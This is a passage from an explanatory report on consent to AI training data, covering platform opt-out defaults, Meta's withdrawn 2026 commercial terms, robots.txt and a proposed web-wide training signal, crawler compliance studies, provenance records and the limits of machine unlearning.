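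The survey also explains why Meta would resist an opt-in rule. If only the 7 percent had agreed, Meta would have lost the posts of more than nine users in ten. More might have agreed if Meta had clearly asked every user, since people who do not mind often say yes when asked, but Meta had no reason to risk it.

### Other users and other platforms

Users elsewhere had less choice. A Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024 that the company had trained on adults' public posts going back to 2007 and had not given Australians the opt-out it offered Europeans. Cole (2026) found in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that the option to object to use by Meta AI did not appear in the United States. It appeared after Cole made the computer seem to be in London, but the form did not open.

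LinkedIn acted much as Meta did. In September 2024 users discovered that LinkedIn had turned on a setting by default that let it train AI on their data, and that it had not yet updated its terms to mention this. LinkedIn left European users out at first, then included them from November 2025 with a right to object.

X is a rare example of a company giving up data it already held. In 2024 it began using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model by default. The Irish regulator took it to court that August, and X agreed not to train Grok on the European posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The regulator acted within weeks and dealt with a single company that still had the data. Recovering posts from a chain of buyers would have been much harder.

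### Anthropic and private chats

Conversations with an AI assistant are private, so a developer cannot justify training on them by arguing that they were already public. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had told consumers that it did not normally train on their chats. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would train on the chats of people on its free and individual paid plans unless they opted out.

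New users made the choice when they signed up. Existing users saw a notice with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, which was already on. They could put off answering until 8 October, but after that they had to answer to keep using Claude. The notice reached everyone who kept using the service, including people who would never have opened the settings menu.

But the switch worked much like a pre-ticked box. A person in a hurry could press "Accept" and agree to training and to Anthropic keeping the data for five years instead of 30 days. In the German cookie experiment by Utz and colleagues, pre-ticked boxes had greatly increased acceptance. People may have taken more care with chats, which are more personal than cookies, but only Anthropic has the acceptance figures.

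Anthropic treated old data more carefully than the other companies did. The change covered only new chats and old ones that a user resumed, so someone who had stopped using Claude in 2024 was unaffected. Anthropic also exempted business customers and developers who pay to use its models in their own software.

Anthropic's change brought it closer to competitors such as OpenAI, which already trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out. By October 2026, according to EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), many AI tools by default collected data on how people used them and used it for improvement.

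### Meta's commercial terms of October 2026

In October 2026 Meta proposed terms that would have let it run automated tools on websites linked to any business that used Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp, and use the content to develop and train its products (Kubicki, 2026, *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*). The terms would have applied even to a shop with a Facebook page that never bought an advertisement. Meta could also have created "test credentials" to reach some pages. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought this might let Meta pose as a reader to get past a news site's registration page.

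Meta's terms had no opt-out, and a business would have accepted them by continuing to use the company's services. This is harsher than consent by default, because a Tumblr user could opt out and keep the blog, while a newspaper could have refused the terms only by giving up its readers on Facebook and Instagram. The employee who runs a company's Instagram account may also have no authority over the articles and photographs on its website, some of which may belong to freelancers.

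Meta said that critics had misread the change. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said the update was "not about scraping news sites". According to Meta, the update combined language from several documents, its crawling would not change, and publishers could still use robots.txt. Meta was partly right, since its advertising terms of August 2025 already let it crawl advertisers' websites. But its general Commercial Terms, dated March 2024, had no crawling clause, so businesses that did not advertise with Meta would have been giving it a new permission.

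On 16 October, a day after the journalism site Nieman Lab first reported the terms, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the use of the content to "advertising and business products". Sam Quigley, a spokesperson for the publishers' association News/Media Alliance, pointed out that Meta could still collect the content and that the terms did not rule out training (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *'We’ve Heard You'*). The objection was fair because a company can hardly develop an AI advertising product without training or adjusting a model.

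Publishers' groups in several countries sent letters on 22 October. The next day Meta moved the start of its updated commercial terms from 30 October to 20 November. Meta said it needed more time to explain the changes, according to Guaglione's *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (2026). An Associated Press report, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (The Free Speech Center, 2026), mentions another complaint, that Meta would not have paid for what it took.

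None of the new terms took effect. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reported that Meta promised on 28 October to consult publishers, then took down the draft and paused the change indefinitely on 5 November. By then, courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions against the terms. On 30 October, the UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. It was concerned that businesses were not "getting a choice on if or how their content is used".

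Meta's existing advertising terms remain in force, and they let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training, according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026). The pause therefore preserved a permission that most advertisers had probably never noticed. The British investigation may still affect that permission. *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the investigation covers both the existing and draft terms, and that evidence gathering is due to run until January 2027.

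Publishers got Meta to stop in three weeks. In 2024 and 2025, regulators had only delayed its training on Europeans' posts, by about a year. Publishers had associations, lawyers and access to politicians, and each had enough at stake to use them, while an individual Facebook user could only submit an objection form.

### The cases compared

| Case | Default | Notice | Old data covered | Reversal | Known opt-out or opt-in rate |
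|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeviantArt, 2022 (outside developers) | Available for training, then unavailable | Announcement at launch | Yes, under the first default | Yes, in about a day | None published |
| Reddit, 2024 (licensing) | Included, with no opt-out | Company announcements and press | Yes | No | No separate choice to count |
| Stack Overflow, 2024 (licensing) | Included, with no opt-out | Company announcement | Yes | No | No separate choice to count |
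| YouTube, 2024 (outside developers) | Not included | Announcement and a new setting | Only if the owner agrees | No | None published |
| Meta in Europe, 2025 (own models) | Included unless the user objects | App and email notices, which about 40% remembered | Yes, from the day the user joined | Paused in June 2024, resumed in May 2025 | None published |
| Anthropic, 2025 (own models) | Switch already on, but users had to answer | On-screen notice to active users | Only chats the user resumed | No | None published |
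| Meta's commercial terms, 2026 (own products) | Included, with no opt-out | Preview of the new terms | Yes, whatever was on the website | Paused before taking effect | No separate choice to count |

The cases broadly follow the pattern of the earlier markets. Companies backed down quickly when the people affected were organised and the change cost little, but kept their policies when they earned money from the archive or trained their own models on it. YouTube, the main exception, chose opt-in without being forced by a scandal or a law, though only for training by other companies.

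### The missing rates

The last column is the most frustrating, because Meta knows how many Europeans sent its objection form and Anthropic knows how many people turned off its training setting. We would learn more about refusal of AI training from either figure than from all the surveys so far, although we still couldn't tell whether users who stayed in were content or inattentive.

One of the few public counts of withdrawals comes from Spawning, a start-up that let artists search for their work in LAION-5B, the collection of image links behind Stable Diffusion. In early 2023 it announced that 80 million images had been withdrawn from training for the model's next version, roughly 1.4 percent of the collection's approximately 5.85 billion entries. Most people with pictures in the collection had probably never heard of Spawning. The 1.4 percent cannot be converted into a share of artists,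 because it counts images and platforms made many of the withdrawals in bulk.

Stock-image agencies should be better able to count opt-outs, because they know who their contributors are and already pay them. Shutterstock licenses contributors' pictures for AI training, shares some of the income and lets them opt out, but it does not regularly publish how many do. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator on its stock collection and paid contributors a bonus, but did not let them opt out, so it has no opt-out rate.

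Some book publishers have used a true opt-in system. In November 2024 HarperCollins asked some authors to license a book to an AI company for three years, with $2,500 going to the author. If an author did nothing, the book was not licensed. Daniel Kibblesmith, a comedy writer, published the offer online and turned it down. HarperCollins has not said what share of authors accepted, and one public refusal is not enough to estimate it. Cambridge University Press also asked its authors to opt in, but it has not published figures that separate refusals from unanswered letters.

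### What creators tell surveys

Surveys suggest that many creators object mainly to AI companies using their work without permission or payment. In 2023 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, found that 90 percent of respondents thought authors should be paid when their work is used to train AI. In 2024 the British artists' rights society DACS reported that 84 percent of the artists it surveyed would sign up for a licence that paid them when AI companies used their work.

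The British government opened a consultation on copyright and AI in December 2024. It favoured letting developers train on published work unless the owner opted out. Of those who answered the online questionnaire, 3 percent supported this, while 88 percent wanted developers to need a licence in every case. People chose whether to take part, and creative organisations urged their members to respond, so the figures do not represent the public or even all creators.

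These answers conflict less with noyb's 7 percent than they appear to, because the German Meta users were asked about giving a company their data for free, while the artists were asked about a paid licence. Similarly, if few video makers turned on YouTube's unpaid setting, many of the others might still accept a fee. But saying in a survey that they would sign a licence doesn't commit respondents to anything, and some of the 84 percent would surely change their minds when they saw the fee offered.

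### The platforms' case for opt-out

The platforms argued that opt-in consent would yield too little text, because a model needs a huge amount and few people will go to the trouble of volunteering theirs. The Cologne judges took this argument seriously. It is strong against an opt-in setting buried in a menu but weaker against a question that every active user has to answer, and Anthropic showed that asking such a question is practical. A developer may also not need any particular platform's posts, since it can buy text elsewhere or pay people to write it.

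Representativeness is a better argument, especially for small languages. Meta said that it needed European posts so that its AI would understand the continent's languages and humour. Iceland has about 390,000 people. If all of them used Meta's services and 7 percent opted in, Meta would have posts from about 27,000 people, who might not write like the rest. In Germany the same rate would give it posts from millions of people. An opt-out rule could therefore benefit Icelandic speakers as a group, even if most of them never thought about it. But volunteers can also do a good deal. In 2023 about 40 Icelanders helped OpenAI improve GPT-4's Icelandic.

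Platforms can also say that each user has very little at stake. Reddit's deal with Google was worth about $60 million a year, and its prospectus counted more than one billion posts and 16 billion comments:

$60,000,000 ÷ 17,000,000,000 = $0.0035, or about a third of a cent for each post or comment per year.

At that price, it makes no sense to negotiate with each user. HarperCollins could ask its authors individually because each book was worth thousands of dollars. The price per post is low because buyers have billions of others to choose from, and someone who described an illness in a support forum may still mind a great deal that the post was sold. The low price is a good reason not to require a separate contract for every comment, but it doesn't justify refusing an opt-out, since a platform loses almost nothing when one person's posts are withheld.

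The last argument is that the content is already public. This is reasonable for Facebook pages and Reddit threads that anyone can read, but it doesn't apply to chats with an assistant. Even public posts are harder to withdraw from training than from readers. If someone deletes a post they regret, search engines will eventually drop it, but the deletion does not remove what a finished model has learned from it.

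## Web-wide signals against AI training, 2019–2026

In 2025, someone who wanted to keep their words out of AI training had to find one setting at LinkedIn, another at Anthropic and an objection form at Meta. Each AI developer also ran its own crawlers and expected website owners to refuse them by name. Since 2019, legislators, engineers and eventually AI developers have tried to replace these separate refusals with one that any company's software can read. Such a signal would be a central opt-out, like the Do Not Call registry, which worked, and Do Not Track, which failed.

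### Refusing crawlers by name

The robots.txt file began in 1994 as an informal way to keep crawlers from overloading websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, made it a formal one in 2022. Suppose a site owner wants to refuse training by OpenAI, and also wants to stay out of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that many AI developers have used. The owner could write:

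```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot and CCBot are the two organisations' crawlers, and the slash covers every page on the site. ClaudeBot, which collects training data for Anthropic, is not on the list, so it may copy everything. The owner could use an asterisk instead of a name to cover every crawler without its own rule, but that would also turn away search engines.

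A list of blocked crawler names goes out of date whenever a company starts a new crawler or renames an old one. In July 2024, 404 Media reported that hundreds of sites were blocking two names that Anthropic no longer used, while ClaudeBot was free to copy their pages. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) tracked fourteen AI crawler names from eight organisations. Some of these crawlers collect training data, some build an index for AI search, and some fetch a single page when a person asks an assistant to read it.

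Volunteers who develop the free WordPress software considered maintaining a list of AI crawlers for everyone to use. In 2024 the developer jeherve proposed, in *Reading Settings*, a switch that would use a site's robots.txt file to refuse known AI crawlers. Another participant wanted it on by default, so that 43 percent of the world's websites would suddenly refuse them. A third, peterwilsoncc, thought the job was best left to optional plugins, arguing that AI companies were multiplying too fast for volunteers to keep up, that an incomplete list would favour whichever companies it missed, and that the file would restrain only "the more ethical providers".

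Naming crawlers also conflates permission to copy a page with permission to use the copy. Google distinguished the two in a video described in *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026), saying that robots.txt covers crawling but not the use of content. Google had already made one exception with Google-Extended, which is listed like a crawler but lets sites tell Google not to train future Gemini models on pages that its ordinary search crawler has copied.

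### Europe's right to refuse text and data mining

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive gave website owners a legal reason to signal that they reserve their rights, before generative AI was widely known. It created two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of material. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone else do the same for any purpose, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to reserve it.

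Article 4 makes an owner's consent unnecessary unless the owner opts out, rather than treating silence as consent. The Cologne judges later reasoned in much the same way about Meta's training under privacy law.

Courts soon had to decide which objections counted, and in two cases they rejected objections to automated copying because of how they were written. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court found that the publisher DPG Media had not reserved its rights against a media monitoring firm, because its robots.txt refused only certain AI crawlers by name. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke over a picture that LAION had copied in 2021 while compiling its image collection. The photo agency's website prohibited automated copying in its written terms, but the court did not think software of that time could recognise such a sentence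 as a reservation.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations. Providers can comply by signing and following the EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, though this is not the only way. Companies that sign it promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other widely adopted machine-readable signals. Most of the largest American and European model developers signed, as Cooper (2026) noted in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Meta refused, but the AI Act's duty still applies to it.

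The code's commitment on robots.txt covers crawlers that a company runs itself or has someone run for it. It helps much less when a developer downloads an archive that another organisation compiled earlier.

### Britain's retreat from the same model

The British government proposed a similar exception in December 2024, on condition that rights holders had a workable technical way to reserve their rights. Among questionnaire respondents, 3 percent backed this option, 88 percent wanted a licence to be required in every case, 7 percent wanted to leave the law as it was, and 0.5 percent wanted an exception with no opt-out.

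The respondents were not representative of the public, but in March 2026 the government said, in a report required by Parliament, that it no longer had a preferred option and wanted more evidence before changing copyright law. A developer that trains in Britain therefore cannot rely on an owner's failure to opt out, as it can under the EU exception.

### How many sites refuse

Robots.txt files are public, so researchers can count the refusals in them without anyone's cooperation. This makes the figures better than any available for the platforms' own settings. However, they are counts of websites or text, not people, and they depend almost entirely on which websites a researcher examines.

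*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in widely used AI training collections. Between 2023 and 2024, sites that supplied about 5 percent of the text in one such collection, C4, which was built from a 2019 Common Crawl archive, began refusing AI crawlers completely. Among the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, the share was 28 percent. News publishers acted earlier, and Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that nearly half of the most used news websites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Later figures appear in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), which compares reputable news sites with sites that spread misinformation, and in a study by Mehri and colleagues of a random sample of young software and finance companies.

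| Sample | Date | Refusal in robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Most used news websites in ten countries (Fletcher) | End of 2023 | 48% blocked OpenAI's crawlers |
| Text in C4 (Longpre and colleagues) | 2024 | About 5% fully restricted |
| Reputable news websites (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | May 2025 | About 60% blocked at least one AI crawler |
| Misinformation websites (same study) | 2025 | 9.1% blocked at least one AI crawler |
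| 569 start-up companies' websites (Mehri and colleagues) | 7 October 2026 | 3.2% blocked at least one training crawler |

The differences arise because newspapers sell their writing, while start-ups' websites are mostly advertising and instructions that start-ups want as many people and programs as possible to read. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but they fixed their method before collecting the data and released the results for each site.

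In their sample, 102 sites, or 18 percent of the companies, named at least one AI crawler in these files, but only 18 sites blocked a training crawler. At least 84 of the 102 had therefore named AI crawlers without refusing training, so counting names could overstate how many companies had acted against AI. GPTBot appeared by name in 98 files, but only 11 sites blocked it.

The robots.txt figures can also understate objection. Longpre and colleagues found that sites supplying 45 percent of C4's text restricted crawling in their terms of service. Some of those terms were probably boilerplate that lawyers wrote without AI in mind. Still, crawlers read only robots.txt, and much of the text came from sites whose robots.txt permitted crawling even though their terms restricted it.

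Reputable sites opt out of AI training more often than misinformation sites, so if developers respect the signals, their training data loses reliable reporting faster than fabricated stories. This is a disadvantage of opt-out for people other than the publishers who use it. Developers can license the missing articles, which is what many publishers want, but small developers may not be able to afford them.

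### Whether crawlers comply

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up two websites to test whether crawlers complied with refusals. One site refused all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other refused AI crawlers by name. From September 2024 to March 2025 they recorded which crawlers visited and what they took. In November 2024 they also asked AI assistants, including the ones built into ChatGPT and Meta's products and 23 from other companies, to read the sites.

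Most crawlers that large companies ran for their own purposes obeyed robots.txt. The clear exception was Bytespider, owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Most of the assistants' crawlers did not obey it. Their operators can argue that an assistant fetching one page for one person is more like a browser than a crawler, and browsers don't consult robots.txt. That argument is fair for a page someone reads once, but it would not justify keeping the page for training.

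In a larger experiment, described in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

Both experiments had trouble with crawlers that used false names. A company that wanted to ignore robots.txt could give its crawler the name of an ordinary browser, and someone else's crawler could use the name GPTBot, making OpenAI appear to be ignoring the file. The tests are therefore good evidence about crawlers that give their real names, which are also the most likely to comply.

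A more recent figure sounds alarming but shows less than it seems to. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, the measurement firm ScalePost counted roughly one billion requests in 30 days from crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, across more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15 percent were requests for robots.txt. But a crawler needs to read the file only occasionally, not before every page:

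1,000,000,000 × 0.0015 ÷ 30 days ÷ 50 properties = 1,000 requests per property per day.

That is about one request every minute and a half, which is more than enough to keep up with any change. But ScalePost's figure is an average, so it could hide a crawler that never checks, and it does not measure whether crawlers follow the rules they read.

### The training signal of October 2026

In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to give websites a better way to state their preferences about AI use than listing crawler names. Cooper, director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, traces the group partly to the negotiations over the EU code. The group has adopted two drafts. One defines uses such as "AI training", and the other explains how to add preferences about those uses to a robots.txt file.

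Participants needed long discussions to define training, and longer, more heated ones to define search. According to minutes in the IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials*, the group had removed many contentious terms by March 2026, and some members feared that sites that refused training would vanish from search results. By autumn the group had nearly settled its definition of training and had a provisional one for search. It was still arguing about what to call the use of a page that an AI system retrieves to answer someone's question.

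Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, then proposed a shorter route. On 30 October 2026 he submitted a draft, and on the same day Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would support it. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, left the grammar of robots.txt alone and put the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
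Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses training on the whole site except the press kit. The last line states an explicit preference in favour of training, so the file can record consent as well as refusal, whereas Automattic's setting records only objections. Existing crawler software can read a group in this form, which Cooper considers the draft's main advantage over the working group's own version.

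Older refusals do not carry over. Sasson (2026) explained in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a rule for all crawlers does not match the new name. A file without the new group states no preference, and when Kelley published the draft, no website had the group, including newspapers that had been blocking GPTBot for three years. Their older rules still apply to the crawlers they name, but a developer that a newspaper had not listed would find no shared objection until someone edited the file.

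The four companies promised different things. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, compared their announcements:

| Company | When it will honour the signal | Effect on use at answer time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | None; sites set a separate preference, which allows it by default |
| Google | Early 2027 | Also keeps the site out of cited material in Gemini Apps, unless the site has its own Google-Extended rule |
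| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Not announced; its existing crawler names still apply |
| Anthropic | Had begun work, with no date | Not announced |

The same two lines will therefore have a wider effect at Google than at Microsoft. Google gives sites no way to refuse training and still appear in Gemini's answers, as its documentation describes no separate switch. Microsoft promises that sites can choose "training, grounding, or both" and still appear in its search results (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). Grounding is the industry's word for supplying a model with retrieved pages as it answers.

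Microsoft's change could remove protection from site owners who have already objected. For some years owners could refuse these uses by putting a tag called NoArchive or NoCache on a page. Microsoft will stop treating the tags as refusals on 1 March 2027, and will then allow use at answer time on pages with no new preference, at least until it crawls them again. Sasson reports that once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old tags on all the site's other pages. An owner who updates a few pages early could therefore lose protection on the rest. Microsoft will offer a temporary setting from 15 December 2026 to sites that use the old tags, but their owners have to know about it. By comparison, an objection in the Do Not Call registry lasts until someone else gets the number.

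### What the signal omits

The draft covers only training. Cooper thought leaving out an entry for search was a missed opportunity, since Google and Microsoft together run nearly all web search and could have made "search: yes; AI training: no" a simple and widely understood choice.

The use of articles to answer users' questions is a larger gap for publishers. An assistant that summarises this morning's article can replace a visit to the newspaper's website, while a model trained on the paper's archive may never reproduce an article. Some licensing deals are now largely about the use of articles in answers.

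By June 2026 Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, had imposed a binding requirement on Google, and Google was testing a switch that lets sites opt out of its AI search features, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. The switch does not affect training, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. A site owner who objects to Google using their content for both purposes must therefore set two controls in two places.

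The draft also has no official standing. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, which receives more than a thousand of them each year. Kelley revised this one on 16 November. The working group may adopt it, absorb it into its own draft or take no action. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, told Digiday that for companies to back a draft before the group had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. Cooper said that the draft's formal status may not matter if websites use the signal and the four companies read it.

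### Between do-not-call and Do Not Track

Do Not Track failed because companies never agreed on what it meant, no law required them to obey it, and advertisers rejected it when a browser sent it by default. There is much more agreement about what the training signal means. It covers one use, whose definition is nearly settled, and several of the companies that would have to obey the signal helped write that definition.

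The signal's legal force depends on where the developer does business. In Europe, a machine-readable refusal can remove a developer's copyright exception, and the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting such refusals. This gives the signal some of the force that made the Do Not Call registry work, though nobody has yet tested in court whether it qualifies as a valid refusal. In the United States, the signal is closer to Do Not Track. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary, and the company published *Fair use benefits everyone* the same day. Fair use is the American doctrine under which developers argue that they need no permission to train.

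The dispute over defaults could easily return. In September 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, announced that it would add a different signal, Content-Signal, to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. Its standard version permits search and refuses training. Mehri and colleagues found a Content-Signal line on 26 of their 569 sites, though they did not check which preferences it set. If a company like Cloudflare added Kelley's signal to millions of files, AI developers could argue, as advertisers did about Internet Explorer, that the refusals came from a supplier's default and not from the owners.

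Outsiders will also find it harder to catch a company that breaks its promise. Under the old rules, a visit from GPTBot to a site that had refused it was a violation, and the site's owner could see it in the logs. A company that honours the new signal may still copy the page for search but must leave it out of training, which happens on computers that only the company can inspect. By contrast, people on the Do Not Call registry could detect a violation themselves because they received the call. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* charter excludes both enforcement and the auditing of AI training from the working group's task.

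### Who controls the signal

People who post online often cannot edit the robots.txt file that applies to their work. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 96 percent wanted a tool to deter AI crawlers, but more than 60 percent had not heard of robots.txt. The researchers also examined over 1,100 artists' websites and found that more than three-quarters were on hosting services that did not let customers edit the file.

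Squarespace was the only service in the study with a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, and 17 percent of the artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. In the survey, 96 percent of artists wanted this kind of tool. The 17 percent was measured over artists' sites on Squarespace rather than survey respondents, so the two groups may differ somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Most Squarespace users probably did not know about the switch. The result is some of the best evidence available on how far an opt-out rate for AI training can fall below the level of objection.

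A host may also have its own reasons for refusing crawlers. In 2024 Reddit used robots.txt to refuse most crawlers while it licensed the same posts to Google and OpenAI. The refusal protected Reddit's ability to charge for the posts and did not record any user's objection to training. WordPress.com customers can now choose which crawlers to refuse, but that choice does not affect what Automattic licenses. Keller and Thomson (2026) acknowledge in the working group's draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server. A developer cannot tell whether the author, the host or a piece of software chose it.

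The signal also applies to a web address, not to the work published there. Each subdomain needs its own file, so a refusal on a company's main site does not cover a blog at a separate address. Publishing software adds further gaps. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Can Track Content Rights, but AI Training Rules Remain Disconnected* (2026) found that editors using Drupal, a system many large publishers use, could record a licence for each photograph, but that the documented tools did not turn this record into a signal about AI training.

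When somebody copies a poem to another website, that site's robots.txt applies to the copy instead of the original site's. The Do Not Call registry avoided this problem because a telephone number stays the same however many companies sell it, and each caller has to check the registry. No equivalent check exists for text or images, and the IETF group's charter rules out building a registry of preferences.

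Signals have even less effect on older archives. Refusing AI crawlers in 2023 did not remove a newspaper's articles from C4, which was built from copies made in 2019. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at the advertising company Raptive, called the October signal "window dressing", partly because the four companies had not promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying from other firms that scrape the web. He still thought it worth having as one of "about 1,000 things you need to do".

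## Where consent by default fails as a record of provenance

A robots.txt file applies to a web address and a platform's opt-out setting applies to an account, but copyright protects a work and data protection law protects a person. To show that it had permission to train on a particular drawing, an AI developer needs a record that traces the drawing from the person who made it to the data set.

### What the record must contain

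A useful provenance record has at least five entries. A platform with an opt-out rule usually has good information for some of them and very little for others:

| Entry | Question it answers | What the platform usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who made the work, and where did this copy come from? | The account that posted the copy |
| Rights held | Who owned the work, and what did they let the platform do with it? | The terms that the account holder accepted |
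| Permitted use | Did the owner allow AI training? | An empty field, unless the account holder objected |
| Date | When did the owner post the work, and when did the buyer get it? | Both dates |
| Later withdrawal | Has the owner objected since, and have all recipients acted on it? | The date of the objection, but often not what recipients did |

The main weakness is that Automattic's software stores only objections to sharing. A blogger who read the announcement and did not mind has the same empty field in the database as one who died in 2019 and never saw it.

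### One drawing from 2015 to 2025

Suppose an artist posts a drawing on a blogging platform in 2015, and another blog reblogs it. She stops logging in after 2018. In 2024 the platform introduces an opt-out setting and licenses its archive to an AI developer. She hears about this in 2025 and objects. The provenance record can be wrong here even if everyone acted in good faith.

When the artist opened her account, she accepted the platform's terms of service. Such terms then typically gave the company a broad licence to copy, display, adapt and sublicense posts to run and improve its service. Lawyers could argue about whether that licence covers selling the archive to the maker of an image generator. But the artist cannot have knowingly agreed to such a sale, since the public had hardly any access to image generators before 2022. If the platform has since added AI training to its terms, that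 change is retroactive for her drawing. She may also have made the drawing for a client who bought the copyright, and platforms rarely check who owns it.

The reblog puts a copy on the blog of someone who never had any rights in the drawing. If the platform applies its setting blog by blog, the artist's objection covers her own blog and leaves the other copy in the archive. A reblog normally links to the original post, so a careful platform could exclude both. It could not do so as easily if fans had saved the picture and uploaded it again. Suppose three strangers' blogs have such copies, and 5 percent of all blogs have opted out. If the three owners decide independently, the chance that all three have opted out is

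0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

By 2024 the artist has been away for six years and may no longer check the email address she signed up with. The platform knows when she last logged in, so it knows she has not seen any notice on the site since then. It could leave out everyone who had not logged in after the notice appeared, though that would remove much of the older material and make the data less representative. It could also give the buyer each account holder's last login date, which would take very little effort and would let the buyer tell which users had no chance to see the notice on the site.

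The platform may also export the wrong records, as Tumblr's staff did when their query included private answers and posts from deleted blogs. If the artist had made her drawing private in 2017, a similar mistake could send it to the developer as a public post, and the developer could not easily notice the error.

The developer may then pass the drawing to a contractor or another company. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers a similar chain in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Under the guidelines, a developer that trains on someone else's scraped data set is in principle responsible for its own use, and the scraper is not responsible for that reuse. The guidelines recommend that the developer tell the public how to contact the company that supplied the data. They do not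 cover an organisation's use of its own records, but the artist would need the same information about every company that received her drawing.

When she objects in 2025, she first has to get back into an account she has not used for seven years. The platform can then leave her blog out of future exports and ask the developer to delete its copy. Even if the developer deletes it promptly, the reblogged copy may remain, a contractor may still have the file, and the developer may already have trained a model on her blog.

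### Retraining and unlearning

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the training process adjusts slightly each time it uses an example. The model does not normally store a file of the drawing, and deleting the drawing from the data set does not change the weights. The EDPB acknowledges in its guidelines that, with current technology, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

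The certain remedy is exact retraining, in which the developer removes the drawing from the training data and trains a new model from scratch. Nobody needs to test whether the drawing's influence has been removed, because the new model was never trained on it. Retraining for each objection would be far too expensive, but a developer can collect objections and apply them when it trains the next model it already planned. The old model stays in use until then, and if the developer has published its weights, other people can keep copies indefinitely. The drawing could also influence the new model if the developer trains it on the old model's output.

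Researchers have tried to reduce the compute needed for exact retraining by splitting the data into parts and training a separate small model on each. With 20 equal parts, one objection requires retraining only one small model, which takes about 5 percent of the compute of full retraining. But a group of small models is usually less capable than one large model trained on everything.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead. The aim is for it to behave as if it had never used the unwanted data. Training normally reduces the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training examples. Many unlearning methods do the reverse for the examples they want it to forget. They adjust the weights to increase

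average loss on the data to forget + λ × average performance on a sample of the other data.

The second term keeps the model from getting worse at everything else, and λ sets how much that term counts. Other methods add instructions to the model's input or filter its output, which leaves the information in the weights.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests five methods of making a language model forget information by changing its weights. The researchers trained a model to memorise the birth years, blood types, social insurance numbers and postcodes of 400 invented people, then used each method to make it forget some of these details. After one of the methods, the model typically answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense. But the method had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the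 model's ranking of possible letters and digits, so the researchers recovered up to 97 percent of the forgotten postcodes by picking the least likely character at each step. Someone else who knew how the method worked could do the same.

The 97 percent figure is the highest result, for one method and one kind of information, and the researchers had full access to the model. Someone chatting with a commercial assistant could not do the same, but anyone with the right skills could try it on a model with published weights.

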